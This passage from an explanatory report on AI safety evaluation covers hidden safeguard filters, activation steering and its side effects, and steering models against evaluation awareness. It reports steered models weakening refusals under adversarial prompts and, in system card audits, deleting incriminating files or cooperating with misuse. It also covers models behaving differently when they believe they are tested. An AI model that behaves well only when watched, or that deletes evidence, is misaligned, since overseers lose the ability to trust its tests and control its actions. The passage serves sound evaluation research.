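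The claim also had an exception at launch. Fable 5 had a safeguard against helping to develop frontier language models, and users were not notified when it acted. A session affected only by that safeguard would show no fallback, yet its answers could differ from those of Mythos 5. In a statement that the software developer Willison quoted, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Hiding the filter therefore made it more transparent in Ligatti and colleagues' sense, but less transparent in the everyday sense. After complaints, the company apologized and made the safeguard visible, and it told Fortune (2026) that its work on the classifiers might cause more false positives.

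A filter leaves the model itself unchanged, so some test results carry over to the filtered system. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the underlying model is the same. This inference is reasonable for single responses that pass the filter, but weaker for long tasks, where a refusal notice or a second model can change the context.

Results for the whole product depend on what happens after a flag. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's classifiers stopped the model from making any progress on a set of hacking tasks, but Anthropic ran that test in a mode that blocks responses without falling back to Opus 4.8. With fallback on, a user who sent the same tasks would get whatever help Opus 4.8 and its safeguards allow.

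## Steering meant to change one trait and keep the rest

A developer who steers a model wants its behavior to change, so "unchanged" can only mean unchanged apart from the target. For example, a developer might want a model to refuse fewer harmless requests but still refuse harmful ones, and to write and calculate as well as before. Such steering is judged by its specificity, the degree to which it changes only the trait it targets. Requiring the steered model's output distribution to equal the base model's would be the wrong standard, because steering that met it would have failed to change the target trait.

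### Adding a vector at one layer

The usual steering method adds a vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ at one layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Developers often compute $v$ as a difference in means. They run the model on examples that show the trait and on examples that don't, average the activations at the chosen layer over each set, and subtract one average from the other. Some then add the vector at a single token position, and others add it at every position in the prompt and the response.

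Nothing in the formula confines the effect to one trait. If the examples of honest answers are also longer than the dishonest ones, $v$ partly encodes length. Even a vector free of such accidents still passes through all the later layers. As a first approximation, suppose that these layers multiply a small change by a matrix $W$, and that behavior $j$ grows stronger as the activations move along a direction $r_j$. Steering then changes behavior $j$ by

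$$\alpha \langle Wv, r_j \rangle.$$

There are no side effects only if $Wv$ is perpendicular to $r_j$ for every behavior except the target.

### Capability retention

The usual check for side effects is capability retention, measured as the change in a benchmark score $m$ between the base model $P$ and the steered model $Q$:

$$\Delta = m(Q) - m(P).$$

If $\Delta$ is close to zero, the developer concludes that the model has kept its abilities. This check takes little compute and detects steering strong enough to damage the model's language or arithmetic.

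An unchanged benchmark score is weak evidence that nothing else has changed, because a benchmark samples few behaviors. A model could start flattering users or helping with harmful requests and still get the same score on MMLU's exam questions. The score is also an average. MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if they had equal weight, a 30-point drop in one of them would lower the total by about half a point. As with the compressed models discussed earlier, gains on some questions can also cancel losses on others.

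Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, reviewed 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight came with a check of fluency or benchmark scores, and two with some check of behavior closely related to the target. None came with a test of whether that related behavior held up under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions. The paper therefore divides specificity into three kinds:

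- General specificity: the model keeps its fluency and its performance on unrelated tasks.
- Control specificity: the model keeps a named behavior that lies close to the target. When the target is fewer needless refusals, the control behavior is refusing harmful requests.
- Robust specificity: the control behavior also survives a change in the inputs, such as adversarial prompts.

### Fewer needless refusals, weaker refusals under attack

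Goyal and Daumé compared five steering methods for reducing needless refusals in four small chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 2B. Four of the methods add a vector, which each computes differently. Difference in means subtracts averages, a linear probe uses a classifier's weights, a supervised vector is trained to make good example answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines the training aims of the previous two. The fifth method, partial orthogonalization, computes a direction for needless refusals, reduces its overlap with the direction for justified ones, and removes the result from the activations.

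The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row gives the base model's scores, and the other rows give the changes from those scores. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score from the classifier Llama Guard 2.

| Method | Answers to harmless requests | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
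| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | +0.05 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.06 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.01 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

Under adversarial prompts, safety fell from 0.55 to between 0.25 and 0.36, and it fell by 0.05 to 0.18 on the other three models. A developer who looked only at the middle columns would probably still approve most of these methods.

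The results in the middle columns don't rule out meaningful side effects. Goyal and Daumé found no statistically significant change in Llama's general abilities, but two methods lowered its MMLU score by 7 and 8 points. With 500 questions, the margin of error for a difference between two such scores can be about 6 points, so smaller losses could easily go unnoticed. On plain harmful requests, a fall in safety from 0.97 to 0.93 means that the harmfulness score more than doubled, from 0.03 to 0.07.

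The contrast between the two safety columns may come partly from their different starting scores. Suppose that steering lowers the log-odds of a safe response by 1 on every request. A request with a 97% chance of a safe response then drops to 92%, while one with a 55% chance drops to 31%. These drops of 5 and 24 points are close to the table's averages of 4 and 25. If so, steering weakened Llama's refusals on every request, and the plain test was too easy to reveal it. The calculation is rough because it treats an average over many requests as a single probability. The explanation also doesn't fit Gemma, where all five methods raised safety on plain requests by 0.04 and lowered it under adversarial prompts by 0.10 to 0.16.

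Goyal and Daumé's own explanation fits the Gemma results better. They plotted the activations and found that harmful requests under adversarial prompts lie close to harmless requests. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also makes it more willing to answer these harmful ones. The plot supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because it shows only two dimensions of the activations.

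Training on the control behavior didn't solve the problem. For the four methods that add a vector, the training examples behind the table included harmful requests paired with refusals, but leaving them out gave similar results, with falls of 0.27 to 0.32 on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers also chose each method's strength to maximize the gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with plain harmful ones. This tuning protected the control measure, which helps explain why the control measure held up better than the one they didn't tune for.

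A second experiment found the same pattern with no attacker involved. The researchers steered the models to trust a supplied text over their own memory when the two disagree, as when the text names a different winner of the 1994 college basketball championship. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy on such questions from 0.35 to between 0.52 and 0.57, and accuracy without any text stayed within 0.06 of its original 0.49. But when the text was about a related but irrelevant topic, such as the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 0.46 to between 0.21 and 0.25. A developer who had promised that the rest of the model's behavior would stay the same would have broken that promise, even if this drop is seen as the target trait appearing where nobody wanted it rather than as a side effect.

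### Sixty-seven behaviors on three models

Goyal and Daumé chose in advance which neighboring behaviors to check. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, instead measured 67 behaviors at once, from concision and initiative to detecting harmful intent. They tried to steer each one on Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. For each behavior, they found the range of steering strengths that left the text intact, took five strengths from that range, and generated four responses at each strength to each of 96 prompts, for a total of about 128,000 responses per model. Another language model then scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviors.

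The result is a cross-effect matrix. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is the slope of behavior $j$'s score as the strength of steering on behavior $i$ increases, averaged over prompts. The diagonal entries show whether steering changes the behavior it targets, and the other entries are the side effects. The researchers kept only the rows where steering reliably moved its own target.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
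|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviors that steering reliably moved | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Significant side effects | 1,124 | 1,676 | 1,562 |
| Average per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Share of tested pairs | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Pairs with opposite signs in the two directions | 39 | 95 | 53 |

The median significant side effect moved the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the full range of steering strengths, so a developer who used only part of the range would see a smaller change. On the two larger models, the largest tenth of these side effects moved the score by more than about 0.75 points. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007, so the side effects come from the particular directions and not simply from disturbing the activations. The experiment could not detect effects smaller than about 0.10, so pairs without a significant side effect are not necessarily independent.

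A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. For instance, steering a model to take more initiative tends to make its explanations deeper and its answers less concise. Length alone accounts for at most 19% of the side effects, and about half of the significant ones remain when the researchers remove the main pattern. The number of side effects varies widely with the behavior being steered. On Gemma 3 4B, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviors, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected 9.

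These figures depend on the language model that did the scoring. A second model's scores agreed closely with the first's (rank correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the first model's ordering on only four of fifteen headline behaviors. The matrix is therefore good evidence that steering one behavior changes many features of the text, but weaker evidence that people would label those features the same way.

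### Why cosine similarity is a poor safety check

Developers sometimes compute the cosine similarity between a new steering vector and the vector for refusal. If it is near zero, they infer that steering with the new vector won't affect refusals. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal.

Cosine similarity can't predict side effects in general, because it is symmetric, while steering toward one trait can affect a second trait differently than steering toward the second affects the first. On Gemma 3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18–26% had opposite signs like this.

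A two-dimensional example shows how that can happen. Let behavior A have steering vector $v_A = (1, 0)$ and grow along $r_A = (1, -1)$, and let behavior B have $v_B = (0.6, 0.8)$ and grow along $r_B = (0.5, 1)$. For simplicity, assume the later layers leave the change as it is. Each vector increases its own behavior. Steering with $v_A$ changes B by $\langle v_A, r_B \rangle = 0.5$, but steering with $v_B$ changes A by $\langle v_B, r_A \rangle = 0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$. The cosine between the two steering vectors is 0.6, which would suggest that each one increases the other behavior too. The cosine compares only the directions that produce the behaviors, $v_A$ and $v_B$, which differ from the directions that reveal them, $r_A$ and $r_B$.

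Ong and colleagues therefore predict side effects with the formula $\langle Wv_i, r_j \rangle$. They estimate $W$ and the $r_j$ from one to two thousand ordinary responses, without steering the model. For behaviors left out of the fitting, the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Measurements repeated on different prompts correlated at 0.79 to 0.91, so most of the pattern remains unpredicted.

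The method is better at predicting the sign of a change. Among the largest predicted effects, it was right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. That is useful for deciding what to test first, but a developer could hardly rely on it to skip the test. The method estimates the size of a change less accurately than the simple rule of expecting large changes in whichever behaviors other steering vectors have already moved a lot.

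### The prompting baseline

Stronger steering generally brings larger side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 activation steering methods with two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to make the model work a given concept into its answers, even when the concept had nothing to do with the question. They measured side effects in 11 areas, including fluency, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and refusals. They expressed the loss in each area as a share of the scale used to measure it, then averaged the 11 losses.

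Several activation methods had a stronger effect on the target concept than a written instruction, but all of those methods also had larger average side effects. Another language model wrote the instruction, a short prompt for each concept. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B on English prompts. All columns use scales from 0 to 2, and each method runs at the strength that gave the best balance of the three scores.

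| Method | Gain in target concept | Loss of relevance to the question | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning of a few added weights) | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| A-PSR (learned steering at every layer) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Averaging 11 side effects, like averaging benchmark questions, can hide a large loss in one ability. A method that destroyed one of the 11 abilities and left the others intact would have an average loss of 0.09, which is better than A-PSR's 0.12 on the 9B model. Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depends on equal weights by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, more than 99.8% of draws had no method that beat the written instruction on both counts. When a few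 side effects carried most of the weight, this share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger one. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that does better than the written instruction.

The task also limits how far the result generalizes, because forcing an unrelated concept into an answer makes the answer less relevant almost by definition. A developer who steers for honesty isn't trying to insert an unrelated concept. Some weak steering even improved scores on benchmarks such as MMLU. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they too came from the particular direction.

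### Steering only when a condition holds

If steering harms responses that didn't need it, an obvious remedy is to leave those responses alone. Conditional steering multiplies the added vector by a gate:

$$h' = h + g(h)\,\alpha v.$$

*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes CAST, an early version of gated steering in which developers compute a second vector for the condition, such as a harmful request. The gate is 1 when the cosine between the activations and this vector exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. If the gate stays at 0 throughout a response, the steered model computes what the base model would, up to rounding. As with an output filter, the claim is that only flagged cases change.

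*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses a gradual gate. A small classifier at each layer estimates how much each token's activations resemble unwanted text, and steering is stronger where the estimate is higher. On Qwen2.5 7B, uniform steering reduced the toxicity rate of completions from 29.4% to 14.2%, CAST reduced it to 11.1%, and uniform steering with the gradual gate reduced it to 9.8%. The researchers selected each method's strength so that MMLU fell by at most 3% and perplexity rose by at most 5%, so the selection partly guaranteed that the model would retain its abilities. Within those limits, adding the gate reduced toxicity further. However, a gradual gate never reduces the strength to zero, so it changes every token's activations at least a little.

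Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested the idea on larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. They used system prompts to make the models dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back. Let $v$ be the steering direction, scaled to length 1, $\rho$ a token's position along it, and $m$ the boundary that a classifier draws between good and bad behavior. One of their methods adds $2\alpha(m - \rho)v$ when $\rho$ is below $m$ and nothing otherwise, so tokens just short of the boundary barely move. Two such selective methods preserved scores on general tests better than uniform steering and caused much less repetition in long conversations. The exception was honesty steering on Llama, where one of the two also lost capability.

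A gate makes side effects less frequent, but it doesn't make them smaller when it opens. *GAPS* (2026) makes this point about CAST and the gradual gate, which apply the whole vector even to neurons that carry no information about the trait. Its method adds a separate gate for each neuron.

*Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) tests what happens when the gate opens by mistake, using speech models that listen while they talk. The method adds a vector when it detects that the user is interrupting. To imitate a faulty detector, the researchers added the vector at random moments while a model was answering questions. Answer quality fell gradually as the false alarms became more frequent, so occasional errors did little damage.

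As with streaming filters, errors add up when the gate makes a decision at every token. If it opened wrongly at one token in 1,000, about 86% of 2,000-token responses would contain at least one steered token. Steering a single token may not visibly change a response, but a developer can't describe such a system as leaving harmless responses untouched.

Adversarial prompts are a bigger problem for the detector than random errors, and their effect depends on what the steering is for. If the gate opens for harmful requests and the vector strengthens refusal, an attacker who keeps the gate closed gets the base model's behavior, so the model is no less safe than it was without steering. But if the gate opens for requests that look harmless and the vector weakens refusal, Goyal and Daumé's plot suggests that harmful requests under adversarial prompts would open it too, making the model less safe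 than the base model. None of these papers tests that case, but the risk follows from using the same activations to decide when to steer and how.

Conditional steering therefore moves much of the problem to the detector. This is still progress, because measuring a detector's false alarms and misses on labeled examples is easier than checking dozens of possible side effects on every kind of prompt.

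### When side effects are acceptable

Defenders of steering can object that a developer who wants a different trait has to change something, so steering should be compared with the alternatives rather than with the base model. Those alternatives have side effects too. In Yang and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning had a weaker effect on the target than A-PSR and reduced relevance and fluency more. Even the written instruction made answers less relevant. Steering also has the advantage that an operator can adjust its strength continuously and switch it off without retraining.

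A user's message can override an instruction in the prompt, a weakness of prompting that this comparison misses. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors both to introduce a concept and to suppress it. On Gemma models from 2B to 27B, the vectors came closer than earlier methods to matching prompting's performance at introducing concepts. When used for suppression, they kept working under adversarial prompts that overrode a written instruction. Steering can therefore be more robust than prompting when the aim is to keep something out of the output, even though it made Llama less robust when the aim was to reduce refusals.

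The acceptable size of a side effect depends on the use. A change of 0.2 points on a four-point scale may not matter in a tool that rewrites emails, and an evaluator who steers a model to expose hidden behavior may not mind clumsy prose. In the replayed sentences discussed earlier, steering altered the wording of unrelated text, which would rarely matter for either use.

The defense is weaker when a developer wants to keep relying on a safety test of the base model. Fine-tuning would also have changed the model's refusals, so the developer has reason to repeat the test after either method. Important side effects can also be hard to guess from the name of the target trait. For example, Ong and colleagues cite a finding that making a model more concise can make it seem less expert. That may be acceptable in a shopping assistant, but a developer who shortens a medical assistant's answers would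 need to check whether they still include the warnings.

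## Which criterion each kind of safety claim needs

A developer who adds an intervention to a tested model can run the safety tests again or argue that the old results still hold. The argument has three premises:

1. The base model met a safety standard.
2. The intervention preserves the model's behavior in some sense S.
3. Whether a model meets the standard depends only on what S preserves.

If all three premises are true, the altered model also meets the standard. Evaluators support the first premise with test results. Developers usually offer some evidence for the second but rarely state the third.

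Suppose a developer steers a model to be more concise, finds that its MMLU score hasn't changed, and concludes that it still refuses harmful requests. That conclusion doesn't follow, because MMLU questions don't test refusals. Goyal and Daumé found that steering can weaken a model's refusals while preserving its general abilities.

The third premise is false if two possible models could match in sense S when only one of them meets the standard, so one way to check the premise is to look for such a pair. A stricter S makes the third premise easier to defend and the second harder. If the outputs were identical, every test result would still apply, but few interventions achieve this, so developers want the weakest criterion that is still sufficient. Strictly, the weakest is always "the result of this particular test didn't change", which a developer can establish only by running the test again.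 A general criterion saves work because a developer can establish it once and rely on it for many tests.

When S is near equality, the base model must also meet the safety standard by a margin at least as large as the change the intervention could cause. Suppose the standard allows misbehavior in at most 1% of responses. Evaluators read 1,000 responses from the base model and find no misbehavior, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. If the intervention's total variation distance is at most 0.5% on the same kind of prompts, they can be equally confident that the altered model's rate is below about 0.8%, which meets the standard. If they had found three cases, their upper limit would have been about 0.8%, and the same intervention could have pushed the rate above 1%.

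### Six safety claims

To support a claim about average misbehavior, a developer needs only this calculation, as long as the distance is measured over the whole unit that evaluators judge. If they judge an agent's misbehavior over a 200-step task, the distance has to cover the whole run. If a watermark is deployed with a single key, the distance must be small under that key, averaged over prompts.

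For a catastrophic act, the margin is usually smaller than any distance a developer could establish, so the developer needs a limit on the probability ratio instead. That limit is of little use unless someone has measured the base model's rate, which the limit multiplies. The first premise is therefore also difficult to establish here. Showing with 95% confidence that the base model commits the act less than once in a million responses takes about 3 million responses with no cases.

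Claims about dangerous abilities have to allow for users who write expert prompts, try many times and check the results. Suppose the base model never writes a working exploit for a program, while the altered model does so in 1% of attempts. Total variation could be as low as 0.01, yet someone who tries 500 times and tests each result has a 99% chance of finding a working exploit. If the base rate were one in a million and no response could become more than 1.22 times as likely, that chance would be at most about 0.06%.

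Sometimes an intervention exposes an ability that the base model's test missed because the model refused or deliberately underperformed. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a search for such hidden abilities. On two sets of practical biology questions, researchers steered the model against refusing and, separately, against treating the questions as a test. Neither intervention significantly changed its accuracy.

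Several copies of a model fail independently only if the intervention preserves their joint behavior. Even then, they are only as independent as copies of the base model, which draw different sampling noise but share the same weights. If one prompt in 100 makes the model fail every time and the others never do, two copies given the same prompt both fail 1% of the time, rather than the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent.

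A claim about refusals requires the altered model to behave almost the same as the base model on every prompt, because attackers look for the prompts where the altered model is weakest. How much the models can differ also depends on how many times attackers can try, since a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. Rerunning attacks saved from the base model's test would check only the base model's weak points.

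Investigators can replay an incident only if the model gives the same answer from the same sampling noise and that noise was recorded. If they also want to inspect the activations behind the answer, those activations must be bitwise identical.

| Safety claim | Weakest general criterion that suffices | Case where a weaker one misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Average misbehavior stays low | Total variation per response, averaged over users' prompts, smaller than the margin | Benchmark scores hold steady while the model starts to flatter users |
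| A catastrophic act stays rare | A limit on how many times as likely any response can become | A total variation of 0.001 allows a one-in-a-million act to happen once in a thousand responses |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | The same limit, on every prompt an expert might write | A 1% success rate is enough for someone who can retry and check |
| Several copies fail independently | The same joint behavior across responses under one key | Each agent's failure rate is unchanged, but all 1,000 agents share a draw and fail together |
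| Refusals hold under adversarial prompts | Near equality on every prompt | Steered models refuse most plain harmful requests but far fewer adversarial ones |
| An incident can be replayed | The same answer from the same recorded draw | The refusal rate stays at 50%, but every individual outcome is reversed |

### Steering a model to stop treating a scenario as a test

In a scenario from the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, a pharmacy system is about to dispense ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. In its reasoning, the model describes this as "a classic agentic safety test" and considers what the "correct" behavior would be. Researchers call it evaluation awareness when a model's text or activations represent the situation as a test. If a model behaves well only when it represents the situation this way, the test is a poor guide to its behavior in deployment.

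In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in audits, compared with about 0.3% of its turns in real coding sessions inside the company.

One remedy is to steer the model's activations away from the representation of a test and run the scenario again. The argument then runs in the opposite direction from the developer's usual one. It starts with the altered model in a test and draws a conclusion about the unaltered model in deployment. Let $m_{\text{steered}}$ be the rate of misbehavior in the steered test and $m_{\text{deployed}}$ the rate in real use. Let $m_{\text{ideal}}$ be the rate the test would give if steering removed evaluation awareness completely and changed nothing else. Then

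$$m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{deployed}} = (m_{\text{steered}} - m_{\text{ideal}}) + (m_{\text{ideal}} - m_{\text{deployed}}).$$

The first bracket contains any awareness that survives the steering and any side effects of the vector. The second contains every other difference between the scenario and real use. The errors can have opposite signs, so a realistic-looking rate might come from two large errors that cancel.

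### From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports the clearest results. The researchers used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. Without steering, the model mentioned being tested in more than 80% of them and misbehaved in none. The researchers then steered against 14 vectors, one at a time. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content", and four were differences between paired prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

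Every vector made the model mention testing less often. The model misbehaved in 8–9% of scenarios with the most effective vectors, and in 1–5% or none with most of the others. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model, misbehaved in about 11% without steering. The effect also depended on the test. Steering produced one or a few misaligned actions on 50 research sabotage tasks, and none on a test about financial crimes.

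Ten random autoencoder features served as controls and led to no misaligned actions in about 1,000 responses. This is good evidence that merely disturbing the activations didn't cause the misbehavior. However, the researchers matched the controls in size to the autoencoder features, not to the four vectors from paired prompts. One of those four, which contrasted being tested with having a conversation, produced the card's example of a reversal, in which the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and the steered model deleted them.

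In 2026, Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models with automated audits. In these audits, another model simulates the users and usually the tools, and a grader scores the behavior. A strength of 1 means the vector is about as large as a typical activation in the middle layer. The controls are differences between neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

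| Model | Strength | Steering against evaluation awareness | Control vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | 0.1 | One of four vectors clearly increased misaligned behavior | Much smaller effects |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 0.1 | All three increased it moderately | Smaller or insignificant effects |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | 0.1 | All three increased it moderately | Smaller increases |
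| Claude Mythos 5, June | 0.01 | One of three clearly increased it | Increases of similar or smaller size |

The increases on Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview were mainly in cooperation with misuse. On three other tests of Opus 4.6, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehavior stayed near zero with every vector. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 experiments on earlier versions of those models, so applying the results to the released versions requires a separate argument that they hold there too.

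### What else the vectors change

Steering at a strength of 0.1 could damage the model's output enough to make the results hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that every vector measurably degraded Opus 4.8's output, and one control did so much damage that the researchers left it out of the chart on output quality. They reduced the strength to 0.01 for Mythos 5, and the damage became negligible.

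At the lower strength, the three evaluation-awareness vectors didn't have clearly different effects from the five controls. If all eight vectors were interchangeable, one of those three would still have the largest effect with probability 3/8, so ranking first is weak evidence of a special effect. The top-ranked vector also significantly reduced how often Mythos 5 mentioned being tested, while the controls didn't consistently raise or lower that rate. This suggests that the vector affects evaluation awareness, but not that the loss of awareness caused the misbehavior.

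A vector for evaluation awareness can also capture other traits. Anthropic cites outside research suggesting that the vector contrasting testing with conversation also makes models friendlier and more conversational, and some internal experiments confirmed this. A friendlier model might cooperate with misuse more often even if it still treated the scenario as a test. Anthropic responds by comparing several vectors, because they are unlikely to share this flaw. In 2025, it also pointed out that its paired prompts didn't mention good or bad behavior.

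That second reply doesn't cover the vector with the clearest effect on Mythos 5. The researchers computed that vector from prompts about agents that behave differently when watched. Such behavior is a form of misconduct, so the vector could represent something about honesty or conduct as well as the setting.

On both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, the steered model often identified a relevant problem in its reasoning but went ahead anyway in its response. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic takes this as tentative evidence that evaluation awareness modestly increases honesty and thoroughness, but the vector might instead have weakened the connection between the model's reasoning and its answer. The steered Sonnet 4.5 deleted the files without discussing the deletion, and Anthropic lists impaired reasoning as a possible cause.

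### Awareness that survives the steering

A model can stop mentioning that it is being tested and still represent the situation as a test. In the blackmail scenario, steering almost eliminated Opus 4.6's stated suspicions that it was being tested. The researchers then used an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, on 50 random tokens from each response. Signs of unstated awareness of being tested became less common but were still fairly frequent. If that awareness restrains the model, the steered test makes deployment look safer than it is.

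However, the measurement may exaggerate how much awareness remains. A response counted as aware if the oracle's reading of any of the 50 tokens suggested awareness. If the oracle had an independent 2% chance of being wrong about each token, it would flag 64% of responses from a model with no awareness.

Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested methods of this kind against a known answer. They trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing models that put the sign § in their answer whenever they recognize an evaluation. Further training taught the model to keep using the sign but to stop discussing evaluations in its reasoning. The presence or absence of the sign therefore labels each response as evaluation-aware or not. Ten linear probes, 22 readouts from a tool called the Jacobian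 Lens, and activation oracles all failed to predict the sign reliably from earlier activations.

This is a serious warning about using such tools to confirm that steering worked, but the label suits exam questions better than alignment scenarios. When the prompt identified the model as one of the fictional family, the retrained model printed the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions and on 0.2% of agentic misalignment scenarios. The original model had said it suspected an evaluation in 13.5% of those scenarios. Telling the retrained model that it was in an evaluation raised the 0.2% only to 0.4%. The researchers also applied tools built on the original model to the retrained one, and the training may have changed the representations the tools relied on.

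The best support for the steering method comes from *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), by Hua and colleagues. According to Donnelly and colleagues, Hua's team trained a model to add type hints to Python code in evaluations but not in deployment, so they could compare the steered model with its known deployment behavior. Steering toward deployment reduced the type hints. This shows that the method can suppress a habit tied to evaluation, but not that it leaves everything else unchanged. A deliberately trained habit may also be easier to steer than caution a model learned in ordinary training. Anthropic built two of its four vectors for Opus 4.6 from the Hua team's prompts, and both had much smaller effects than the vector contrasting testing with conversation.

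Results from one model also don't reliably predict results from another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered several open models toward and away from test awareness and found that the effect on safety differed by model. Developers therefore can't measure a correction once and apply it to every later model.

### When suspicion belongs to normal behavior

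Removing evaluation awareness could also make deployment look more dangerous than it is. Anthropic suggests that wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how Opus 4.6 recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also become suspicious of a real criminal's request, and the unsteered test would predict its behavior better than the steered one. The same may be true of extreme situations, since a real message offering a model the chance to escape its developer's control would also look contrived. Anthropic can't tell whether this is true because it has no reliable source of real transcripts with comparably high stakes.

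Concluding that a situation isn't real doesn't always restrain a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 introduces a measure of seriously harmful actions that a model takes after reaching that conclusion. Mythos 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to cause harm in these scenarios. If a model acts recklessly because it mistakes a real computer for a simulated one, steering it away from that belief should make it more careful. A test with steering therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on misbehavior in deployment.

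The grading also adds some uncertainty. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a critique posted on LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. In the steered audits of Mythos 5, for example, Mythos Preview acted as the investigator.

Steering against evaluation awareness is therefore more useful as a stress test than as an estimate. It showed that a targeted change to Sonnet 4.5's activations could end the model's perfect record on 100 scenarios. But we can't use it to estimate how often the model would delete evidence in a real company, because nobody has measured either bracketed term in the equation.

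### Testing the system exactly as deployed

Evaluators do not need the second and third premises if they test the same configuration that users get. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic repeated its audit with the safety classifiers switched on. Flagged requests about hacking went to Claude Opus 4.8, and those about biology or AI research went to Claude Opus 5. Alignment got slightly worse on several measures because a less well-aligned model took over the conversation, but that model was also less capable of doing harm. Evaluators would have missed both effects if they had reasoned only from tests of Fable 5.1 itself.

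This approach doesn't solve evaluation awareness, because a model can recognize a test in any configuration. It also requires more testing as the number of configurations grows. Five interventions that an operator can turn on or off separately give 32 combinations. Anthropic's main audit ran about 4,100 investigations per model, so auditing every combination would take about 131,000. The audit with fallbacks ran about 720, which makes its margins of error about 2.4 times as wide as the main audit's.

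Updates can quickly make the results obsolete. In June 2026, Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's safeguards within 48 hours, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on LessWrong. The retrained biology filter followed in August. Someone who had evaluated the full product at launch would have needed the transfer argument again after each change, to establish which results still applied.

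Outside evaluators of Fable 5 also had to decide what "as deployed" meant. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, explains that in Claude Code, a coding tool, a flag switched the task to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log. Through the API, the same flag produced a refusal, and evaluators could count the task as a failure or retry it on Opus 4.8. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable 5 alone, and others scored the product, including its refusals and switches to Opus 4.8. Suppose filters flag 20 of 100 tasks, Fable 5 solves 64 of the other 80, and Opus 4.8 solves 10 of the flagged 20. The score is 80% if the evaluator leaves out flagged tasks, 64% if they count as failures, and 74% if Opus 4.8 handles them.

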